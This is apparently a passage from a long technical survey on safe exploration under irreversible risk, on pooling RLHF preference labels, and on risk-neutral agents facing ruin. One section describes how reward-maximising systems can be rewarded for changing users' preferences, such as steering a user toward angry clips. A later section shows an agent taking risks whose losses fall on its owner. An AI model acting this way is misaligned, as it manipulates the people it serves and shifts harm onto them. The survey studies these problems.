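An agent is "incapacitated" if it has not been destroyed and its destruction is no longer "accessible infinitely often". Destruction is accessible infinitely often if there is a computable plan and a recognisable, recurring situation such that following the plan from that situation for a fixed number of steps destroys the agent with probability greater than some fixed ε > 0. Cohen and colleagues compare incapacitation to being in a psychiatric hospital that doesn't let patients have pens. They concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself.

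Incapacity may therefore be harmless, for instance if an agent's builders gradually remove the hazards around it. Suppose a dangerous plan has a 1/4 chance of destroying the agent on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The agent survives infinitely many attempts with probability 1/2. No fixed ε > 0 is a lower bound on the risk of every attempt, so if this is the only danger, the agent counts as incapacitated even though it can still do everything it could before. The theorem shows that an asymptotically optimal agent won't hold back from a lasting danger, but not that every such agent comes to harm.

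The proof also depends on how many environments the agent has to allow for. An asymptotically optimal agent has to take seriously the possibility that a fourth attempt at something pointless leads to Heaven, and then a fifth and a sixth. An agent that maximises expected reward can dismiss such possibilities as too unlikely. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays ½. A second button pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 forever, and the agent initially gives "forever" a probability of one half. If the second button has failed at step 100, that probability is 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another test is worth at most

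(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from never testing again. The agent stops exploring, and if the button would have started working at step 200, it never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour. One of them had wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and chose not to find out.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

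Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that doesn't explore on its own. It starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and another over the possible policies of a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for a while, and hands over control with a probability that rises with this estimate. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

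Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gives 1 point with probability 0.75 per step. A trap deducts 30 points per step forever, so each step in a trap cancels out about 40 steps at a dispenser. Each cell has a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor. It also scored higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 6.7% of steps.

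The guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current state. If Mentee enters a trap, the theorem still holds, because the mentor would do just as badly from there. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly believes to be best.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to close this gap. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose L = 999 and a familiar routine pays 0.9 per step. A new plan that pays 1 per step, but has a probability q of leading to −999 forever, is worth 1 − 1,000q, so the agent prefers the routine if q is above 0.01%.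 If even the best plan has a value of −1 or less, the agent lets a mentor act.

They prove that the agent, while pursuing reward on its own, never causes a simple event unless a mentor has already caused it. An event is simple if a short computer program can recognise it. If a mentor has ever done something dangerous, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do it too.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn from them, less and less often over time. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, it does nearly as well as the best mentor would, again starting from the agent's current position. But on the schedule in the paper's theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still act about 70% of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

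### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues use a stricter definition of regret, the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and then act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. The environment is a multichain MDP with infinitely many states and no resets. At any step the agent can ask what the mentor would do, and this is its only feedback, since it never observes rewards.

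With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same one twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. Describe each state by n numbers, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s. If the mentor's policy is m, then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

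This means that advice for one state works almost as well in a similar state. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from those it has already asked about.

The proof has three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to an easier one.

1. **Learning from occasional answers.** Start with a standard algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action when it sees the right answer every time. Let it ask at random about k times in T steps instead. Its number of wrong predictions is then at most about T/k, ignoring constants and logarithms.
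2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a past state within a distance ε where the mentor recommended the same action. If there isn't one, it asks. A wrong prediction that passes this check adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe.
3. **Earning reward.** Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. One is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other is the loss from taking worse actions in the agent's own states. They show that both parts are small if the total added chance of catastrophe is small. If that total is δ, regret is at most δ(T + 1).

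They choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The agent then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions. Multiplying by Lε gives an added chance of catastrophe of about L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), and multiplying again by T gives a regret of about

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate. For example, with one dimension, L = 1 and 100 million steps, the agent asks about a million questions and makes about 100 wrong predictions. Each wrong prediction adds at most 0.01% to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1%.

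Regret and questions per step both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow when n is large.

| Dimensions n | Growth of regret and questions | Steps until the rate per step falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10²⁰² |

A machine making 1,000 decisions a second would need about 300 billion years to make 10²² of them. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. The difficulty seems to come more from the number of dimensions than from irreversibility, since in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko found a bound with the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which every error is recoverable.

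Plaut and colleagues also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes the agent observes the whole state and knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, which remains an open problem in machine learning. They suggest starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

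### Faster learning in finite environments

Earlier researchers found much faster rates for environments with finitely many states. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can let an advisor choose individual actions. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed threshold. An advisor who avoids traps but otherwise acts at random can meet both conditions.

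The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. But it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action too. Since the advisor never enters a trap, such an action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list.

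Kosoy measures regret against the best policy rather than the advisor, so the agent can do far better than its advisor. An agent that always asked for help would have no regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition but could have a lot by Kosoy's. However, Kosoy's agent needs a suitable list of hypotheses, and the bound on regret grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5.

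In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent can instead specify a policy and request a rollout, which shows what happens when somebody follows it. This requires someone who can simulate the policy or carry it out without trapping the agent, which may be harder than finding an advisor.

In the table, H = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of steps that an agent with discount factor γ effectively looks ahead. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors in regret.

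| | States | Help | Regret | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite | An advisor acts | H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) actions |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite | Rollouts of a chosen policy | √T | log T steps |
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinite | A mentor recommends an action | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |

According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bounds in both earlier papers grow in proportion to the number of states. If there are finitely many states, an agent with enough time can ask about every one, which is impossible in the setting Plaut and colleagues study.

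### Staying close to home

Some methods don't use a mentor. Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if it could probably get back. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. The agent calculates this probability from its beliefs about places it hasn't visited, so it needs some prior knowledge, such as a rough map.

To return safely, the agent must know which route leads back, not only that one exists. Suppose the return route is equally likely to go up or left, and the wrong choice is fatal. The agent can be certain that a return route exists and still have only a 50% chance of picking it. A list of forbidden states doesn't solve the problem either, because the same state and action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general,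 so no efficient method is known. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it also rules out some safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

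| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |

The rover learned least when it ignored safety, because it soon got stuck. In an environment with traps, caution can improve exploration. But a 98% chance of return may not be enough for repeated use. A robot that made 100 trips, each with an independent 2% chance of getting stuck, would have a 13% chance of returning from all of them.

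Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, their agent sees a new input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops committing in parts of that region where it finds evidence of harm. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret is sublinear, but the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions.

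They also prove that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar ones is infinite, then for some reward function, an agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. Expected regret is an ensemble average, so very rare and distant inputs can make it infinite even if the agent loses little in most runs. But caution isn't always enough. If every input is very far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because an agent that always abstains may miss a reward at every step, while one that commits risks a huge loss.

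The model has no traps in the usual sense, since the agent's choices don't affect later inputs. It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which isn't true for a car on a motorway or a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

### When the mentor doesn't know either

Every result that relies on a mentor assumes that the mentor is good enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing AI system that people trust to be safe even if it isn't very capable. They think a mentor can be useful without recognising every danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that the mentor would never happen to take them. Having people watch the agent and block bad actions requires more, since they must recognise the danger in time.

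However, low regret relative to a mentor doesn't mean the agent is safe. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal error at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of surviving. An agent that copied the mentor perfectly would have zero regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition and would almost certainly be destroyed. Kosoy's conditions rule out this mentor, but they require an advisor who never makes a fatal error in any state, including states nobody has seen.

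When a situation is also new to the mentor, the mentor faces the Heaven or Hell problem, so asking for help only means that the mentor guesses instead of the agent. An agent that asks for help in states unfamiliar to it will tend to ask in these situations, and Plaut and colleagues' model doesn't let the mentor answer "I don't know".

Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the problem is transferring it to the machine. Much of that knowledge comes from other people's accidents. Surgeons know which mistakes are fatal partly because earlier patients died. A mentor can therefore give a single agent the benefit of many earlier runs, but only for dangers that came up in some of those runs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, just as someone becomes more careful about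 food after serious food poisoning, though their current model doesn't include this.

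## Pooling preference data across people and over time

Companies that train language models draw on many people's judgement, but they usually combine it into one score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is based on an ensemble average over annotators, which may not match any individual annotator's preferences.

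### Fitting one reward to many people

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), an annotator chooses A with probability

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If a share p of the labels favour A, training looks for the gap that minimises

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P).

This is smallest when P = p, so the fitted gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). If 60% of labels favour A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

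The formula assumes that all annotators have the same rewards (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if their rewards differ, a single Bradley–Terry model generally can't reproduce their combined choices, even if each person follows the formula exactly. Suppose half of all annotators have rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent between them. About 73% of labels then favour A over B, and about 73% favour B over C. A Bradley–Terry model that fits those two figures predicts that 88% will favour A over C, but the true figure is 75%.

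### Two ways to get 60%

The model always fits data on a single pair of answers, so we can't tell from the fit whether preferences vary within or between annotators. Every annotator might favour A 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators might always favour A while the other 40% always favour B. The reward gap is 0.41 either way, and if each person gives only one label, no amount of data can tell the two cases apart.

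In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly what such data cannot determine. They also allow for people who have no preference and pick at random because they have to answer. All three populations in this table produce the same single labels.

| Population | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
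| 60% always favour A, 40% always favour B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always favour A, 80% pick at random | 60% | 48% | 40% |

The last column separates them. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's own average label. Saravanan and colleagues call τ persistent disagreement and prove that

τ/2 = (chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with themselves).

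This gives τ = 0 for the first population, 0.96 for the second and 0.16 for the third. Even repeated labels don't distinguish an annotator with no preference from one whose preference keeps changing, so annotators also need the option of choosing neither answer. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to work out whether a company should average out a disagreement, personalise its answers or ask for more information. A rule that used only single labels did little better than chance.

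If we treat each annotator as a run, the time average is how often that annotator would choose A. In the first population it is 60% for everyone, so the pooled figure describes each person. In the second it is either 100% or 0%, as in a process with several closed classes, so no one's average matches the pooled figure. No published work seems to apply ergodicity to preference data for AI, so this connection is an inference.

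### The same question in psychology

Psychologists have discussed ergodicity explicitly for two decades. Peter Molenaar introduced the question to the field in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), arguing that psychologists studied differences between people and neglected how each individual changes over time. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) gives two conditions that a normally distributed process must meet for results about a population to apply to its members. Every person must follow the same model, and the process must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. Learning and development violate stationarity almost by definition.

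Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, give an example much like the 60% case. If 20% of adults smoke, it doesn't follow that each adult smokes 20% of the time. A correlation across people can also have the opposite sign within one person. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they are more practised, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

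In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured how large the differences are in six datasets, mostly diaries in which people rated their moods once or several times a day. Each dataset can be laid out as a table in which a column shows one person over time and a row shows the group at one moment.

The average ratings for individuals and groups agreed on 14 of 15 measures. But this is weak evidence that moods are ergodic, because the overall average of a table is the same whether we average the rows or the columns first. The 60% figure is weak evidence for the same reason.

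Correlations are more revealing. Across people, depressed mood and loss of pleasure had an average correlation of 0.75, but within one person over time it was only 0.47. The correlation also varied much more between individuals than between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.07. With about 130 observations per person, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 0.07, so most of the variation between individuals is probably real. Fisher and colleagues made nine such comparisons. The average correlation differed between groups and individuals in five, and the spread was 2.1 to 4 times as large for individuals in all nine. *Person, Population, Mechanism* highlights fear and avoidance, which were positively correlated in every group, although a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

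Fisher and colleagues also report that the ratings themselves varied on average 7.85 times as much for individuals as for groups, but this result is less convincing. Averaging over n people divides the spread by about √n, and most of their groups had between 58 and 83 members, so we would expect a ratio of about 8 or 9 from comparing individuals with group averages.

In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried reply that group results can still apply to individuals once researchers account for the relevant differences. For example, if beginners always favour answer A and experts always favour B, a reward model that is given the user's expertise can predict each person's choice. Without that information, it can only predict 60%.

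### What the pooled score ranks

Hidden context is information that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. They assume that data is unlimited and that annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often.

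Rewards learned from pooled preferences can rank answers differently than average utility does. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and the company asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of labels are against it, so including it gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

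If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, including the information would reduce average utility by 0.6, yet the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The ranking learned from pooled comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent random errors, with the same well-behaved distribution, to each answer's utility.

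The Borda count also depends on which answers annotators happen to see. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user. One gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward, at 5. Suppose annotators see X and Y equally often. If Z makes up 2% of the answers they see, standard training ranks Y first, but if Z makes up 4%, it ranks X first. Collecting more data with the same mix of answers doesn't correct the ranking.

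How much this matters depends on what the company wants to know. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. The crowdworkers and experts preferred opposite answers on 29.8% of the pairs, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order under four of five ways of handling the labels. Pooled labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but a poor guide to which answer a particular person would want.

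### Asking the same person again

Few datasets contain the repeated labels needed to test whether annotators are consistent, but those that do suggest that annotators are less stable than the fixed camps in the 60% example. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at two datasets with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

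Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such labels don't express a preference, because some people answer without having an opinion and others form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. If so, one person's average over time may depend on how the question is worded, which would make it as hard to interpret as the average over a crowd.

Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the pooled ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that training treats noise as signal. But part of the effect could come from the rating scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering might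 remove lenient annotators along with careless ones.

Other researchers use repeated labels to decide which ones to trust. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants judged 20 of 1,800 scenarios about robot behaviour more than once, and those who answered more consistently got more weight in the final result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They often chose differently when they had first called one answer only slightly better, so the paper tested models only on strong preferences. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but if everyone really does favour A 60% of the time, inconsistent labels accurately record a weak preference, and giving them less weight would favour people with firm views.

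The formula for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their stable preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work systematically distort their labels. If someone gives both answers on the same tiring afternoon, or remembers their first answer, a passing mood will look like a lasting preference. Collecting the two answers several days apart should reduce this problem.

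### Reward models that allow for disagreement

A simple extension of Bradley–Terry multiplies the reward gap by a parameter βᵢ for each annotator i. Annotators with a high βᵢ follow the shared rewards closely, and those with βᵢ near zero choose almost at random. This handles differences in care or expertise, but still assumes that all annotators share the same ranking of answers. If βᵢ can't be negative, a model fitted to two fixed camps would treat the 40% who always choose B as unreliable and assign a higher probability to A being better.

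Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, each distribution is normal, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They tested the approach on a dataset in which annotators had judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response to 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. When they used a distributional model and scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

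A distribution shows that labels conflict, but not whether different people disagree or individuals answer inconsistently. In the 60% case, the expression inside Φ must be about 0.25. A difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits as well as a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other answers can narrow down these values, but repeated labels from the same people are needed to distinguish two fixed camps from one undecided population.

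Even a little information about who gave which label helps. Shirali and colleagues show that if each label comes with another from the same user, developers can partly correct the training objective to bring it closer to average reward. If every type of user labels every comparison, developers can in principle find the policy with the highest average reward. But if they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reward models, any method guaranteed to find this policy can learn only from comparisons on which all types agree. With two fixed camps, such a method would have to discard the comparison between A and B. To use all the data, developers would need a separate reward model for each type of user, which takes a lot of resources.

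*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individual users. This would solve the problem of averaging across camps with fixed preferences, but it replaces an average over people with an average over one person's past. The paper acknowledges that a user may want more or less detail depending on their expertise, urgency or mood. Someone who preferred long answers for 50 sessions and short ones for the next 50 has an average preference for long answers of 50%, which was not their preference in any session.

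### When the system changes the preferences

People's preferences can change for reasons unrelated to a system, but a system that talks to somebody every day can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on the person's current preferences θ as well as on the states and the action. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. The paper shows that existing training methods may reward systems for influencing people in questionable ways.

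Suppose a user rates long articles at 0.6 and angry video clips at 0.2. After ten sessions of clips, their taste changes permanently, and they rate clips at 0.9 from then on. Over T sessions, articles earn a total of 0.6T, while clips earn

10 × 0.2 + 0.9(T − 10) = 0.9T − 7

if T is at least 10. Clips have the higher total from the 24th session onwards, so a system that maximises total ratings over a longer period will change the user's taste. By the user's original standards, the clips are still worth only 0.2 each. With the delivery robot, looking further ahead made the agent more careful about irreversible damage. Here it makes the system more willing to cause an irreversible change, because the altered user gives higher ratings.

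Collecting new preference data won't reveal the problem, because users surveyed after their tastes have changed will favour clips, and a reward model trained on their labels will make the system seem to have been right all along. The change may also differ between people. If a system recommends more of whatever a user chose before, and this strengthens their taste for it, early chance events could determine where each person's preferences settle, as early draws do in Pólya's urn. The average across users might hardly move, so a company that monitors only the average could miss large changes in individuals.

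Collecting ratings over a longer period doesn't solve this, because the company still has to decide whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count. Averaging over time doesn't avoid the decision, since it gives the most weight to the preferences that last longest, and the system can influence which ones those are.

### Pooling as a choice about whom to serve

A company can reply that it never meant the pooled score to describe an individual. It has to release one model for many people, so it must combine their preferences somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) supports part of this reply, arguing that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule. Shirali and colleagues also see good reasons for a single policy, for instance when the system can't identify a user's type, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters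 more than individual tastes.

A good reply to the charge that pooling confuses two averages is that a chatbot's users all exist, unlike Peters's parallel copies of one person. If everyone must get the same answer, choosing A gives people the answer they prefer 60% of the time, whether 60% of users always prefer A or each user prefers it 60% of the time. A company that cares only about this overall rate doesn't need to know which is the case.

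The reply is weaker as a defence of current practice. Bradley–Terry training doesn't maximise the total benefit to users, and a company deliberately choosing a voting rule would probably not pick one whose winner depends on how often annotators see a third answer. The Borda count can also reject an answer that would beat every other answer in a head-to-head vote.

The total also leaves out how the benefits are spread over time. If everyone favours A 60% of the time, each user usually gets their preferred answer. If 60% of users always favour A and the other 40% never do, the same 40% lose every time, and the satisfaction of the others doesn't compensate them. Learning each user's preference would give everybody the answer they want in the second case, but would change nothing in the first. To find out how much it would gain from learning individual preferences, a company can ask some of its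 annotators the same questions again a few days later.

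## Risk-neutral agents, ruin and irreversible choices

A company that gives one user a bad answer can make up for it with good answers to others, but some choices put everything at stake at once. Suppose a button doubles the total value of the world with probability 0.51 and otherwise destroys everything. Each press multiplies expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after n presses expected value is 1.02ⁿ times its starting level, while the chance that anything remains is 0.51ⁿ. After ten presses, expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything remains is about 1 in 840.

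*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprints a conversation about this gamble between Cowen and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he was willing to keep playing.

The arithmetic is the same as for Kelly's gambler if he stakes everything on each tip and the tips are right 51% of the time. If the agent could stake part of the world's value, the Kelly rule would have it risk 2% of that value per press, but every press stakes the whole world.

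### Accepting, refusing and what each costs

An agent's attitude to the button depends on what it maximises. In this table, v is the value of the world as a multiple of its present value.

| The agent maximises the expected value of | Lowest chance of doubling it accepts now | After two successful presses |
|---|---|---|
| v (risk-neutral) | 50% | 50% |
| √v (concave) | 71% | 71% |
| 1 − e^(−v) (concave and bounded) | 73% | 98% |
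| ln v (growth) | 100% | 100% |

A risk-neutral agent accepts the gamble. If it is allowed N presses, it uses them all, so a longer horizon makes it more likely to destroy everything. If the number of presses is unlimited, it has no best plan, because stopping after n + 1 presses always beats stopping after n, but never stopping destroys everything with probability one. A ceiling on value doesn't help much. If the world can hold at most 1,024 times its present value, the agent stops after ten successes, but it has only a 1 in 840 chance of getting that far.

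With square-root utility, one press has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the button alone, so the agent refuses. But if the chance of doubling were 75%, it would keep pressing, because each press would multiply its expected utility by 1.06. Its chance of surviving 20 such presses is 0.3%. Concavity makes the agent require better odds, but is not enough to stop it from accepting near-certain ruin.

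An agent with a bounded utility function eventually stops gambling, because it has too little utility left to gain. But it also turns down very good gambles. Once the world is worth ten times its present value, the agent in the table refuses a 99.99% chance of doubling it. Bounded utility also makes the value of saving a thousand lives depend on how many other people exist, even if the rescue doesn't affect them, which many utilitarians find hard to accept.

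A growth maximiser refuses any gamble with a chance of total destruction, even one in a billion, however large the gain. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any such chance makes the whole expectation minus infinity. It therefore rejects taking the gamble once as firmly as taking it a thousand times, and it can't rank real policies that all carry some risk of total destruction.

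A participant in *Meetup Notes*, a discussion of Peters's work, suggests extending the Kelly rule to cases without a single long-run average by maximising the median. The participant also gives the main objection, that a median maximiser values a sure $100 the same as a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of being killed. It would also press the button, because the median outcome of one press is a doubled world, although the median outcome of committing to two presses is that nothing is left.

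For an artificial agent, bounded utility seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these options, at least when the quantity is money or computing power, because nobody needs the agent to value its trillionth dollar as much as its first.

### The value of waiting

A risk-neutral agent can still be cautious. The delivery robot is risk-neutral about its reward, but it avoids destruction if it expects to make enough later trips. A risk-neutral agent also has a reason to put off acts it can't undo.

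Suppose an irreversible act pays +100 or −80 with equal chance, and the agent will learn which next period. Acting now is worth

½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10.

If the agent waits, it acts only on good news, and this plan is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

before the cost of delay. It should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 40. If the only cost is discounting, acting now is better only when γ is below 0.2.

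Waiting is worth 40 more than acting now because it avoids an expected loss of ½ × 80. Doubling the good outcome to +200 makes acting now worth 60 and waiting worth 100, so the difference is still 40. If the agent could undo the act without loss on hearing bad news, it would have no reason to wait.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the news is imperfect. If the news is right with probability q, and the agent acts on good news and not on bad, waiting is worth 90q − 40. That is 41 when q is 90% and 32 when q is 80%. When q is below about 56%, the news is too unreliable to change the decision, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

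The idea goes back to two papers from 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land whose value as wilderness is uncertain. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but a planner who develops it can't get the wilderness back. Even a risk-neutral planner should therefore be slower to develop if more information will arrive later. Economists call the extra value of preservation quasi-option value. In the other paper, Claude Henry published a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect.

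An agent that maximizes expected value waits here if it compares whole plans. If it compares only acting now with never acting, it finds expected values of 10 and 0, and acts. The calculation uses a single ensemble average over what the agent might learn, so it doesn't require the choice to be repeated or assume ergodicity.

Inaction can be irreversible too, since a patient may die while the doctor waits for a test result. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent learns nothing until it acts, so waiting doesn't help unless it can ask a mentor.

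The threat of ruin can also make an agent take more risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents whose run ends when their resources do, and finds that this makes some risk-averse and others risk-seeking. Suppose a trading agent has $100 in its account, its owner must cover any debt beyond that, and both are risk-neutral. A trade has an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $500. The owner expects to lose $100 on the trade. The agent's run ends when the account is empty, so it counts only the first $100 of the loss and expects to gain $100.

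### Whose average, if there are many copies?

Peters objected that an expected value averages over parallel copies of a person who can't share their winnings. For an AI agent, the parallel copies may actually exist, because a developer can run thousands of them at once, and they can share their winnings.

Several players each stake all their wealth on the coin toss that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. They toss separate coins, then pool their wealth and divide it equally before the next round. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round however many players there are, but the growth rate, again in log terms, depends on the number of players.

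| Players in the pool | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +3.9% |
| No limit | +4.9% |

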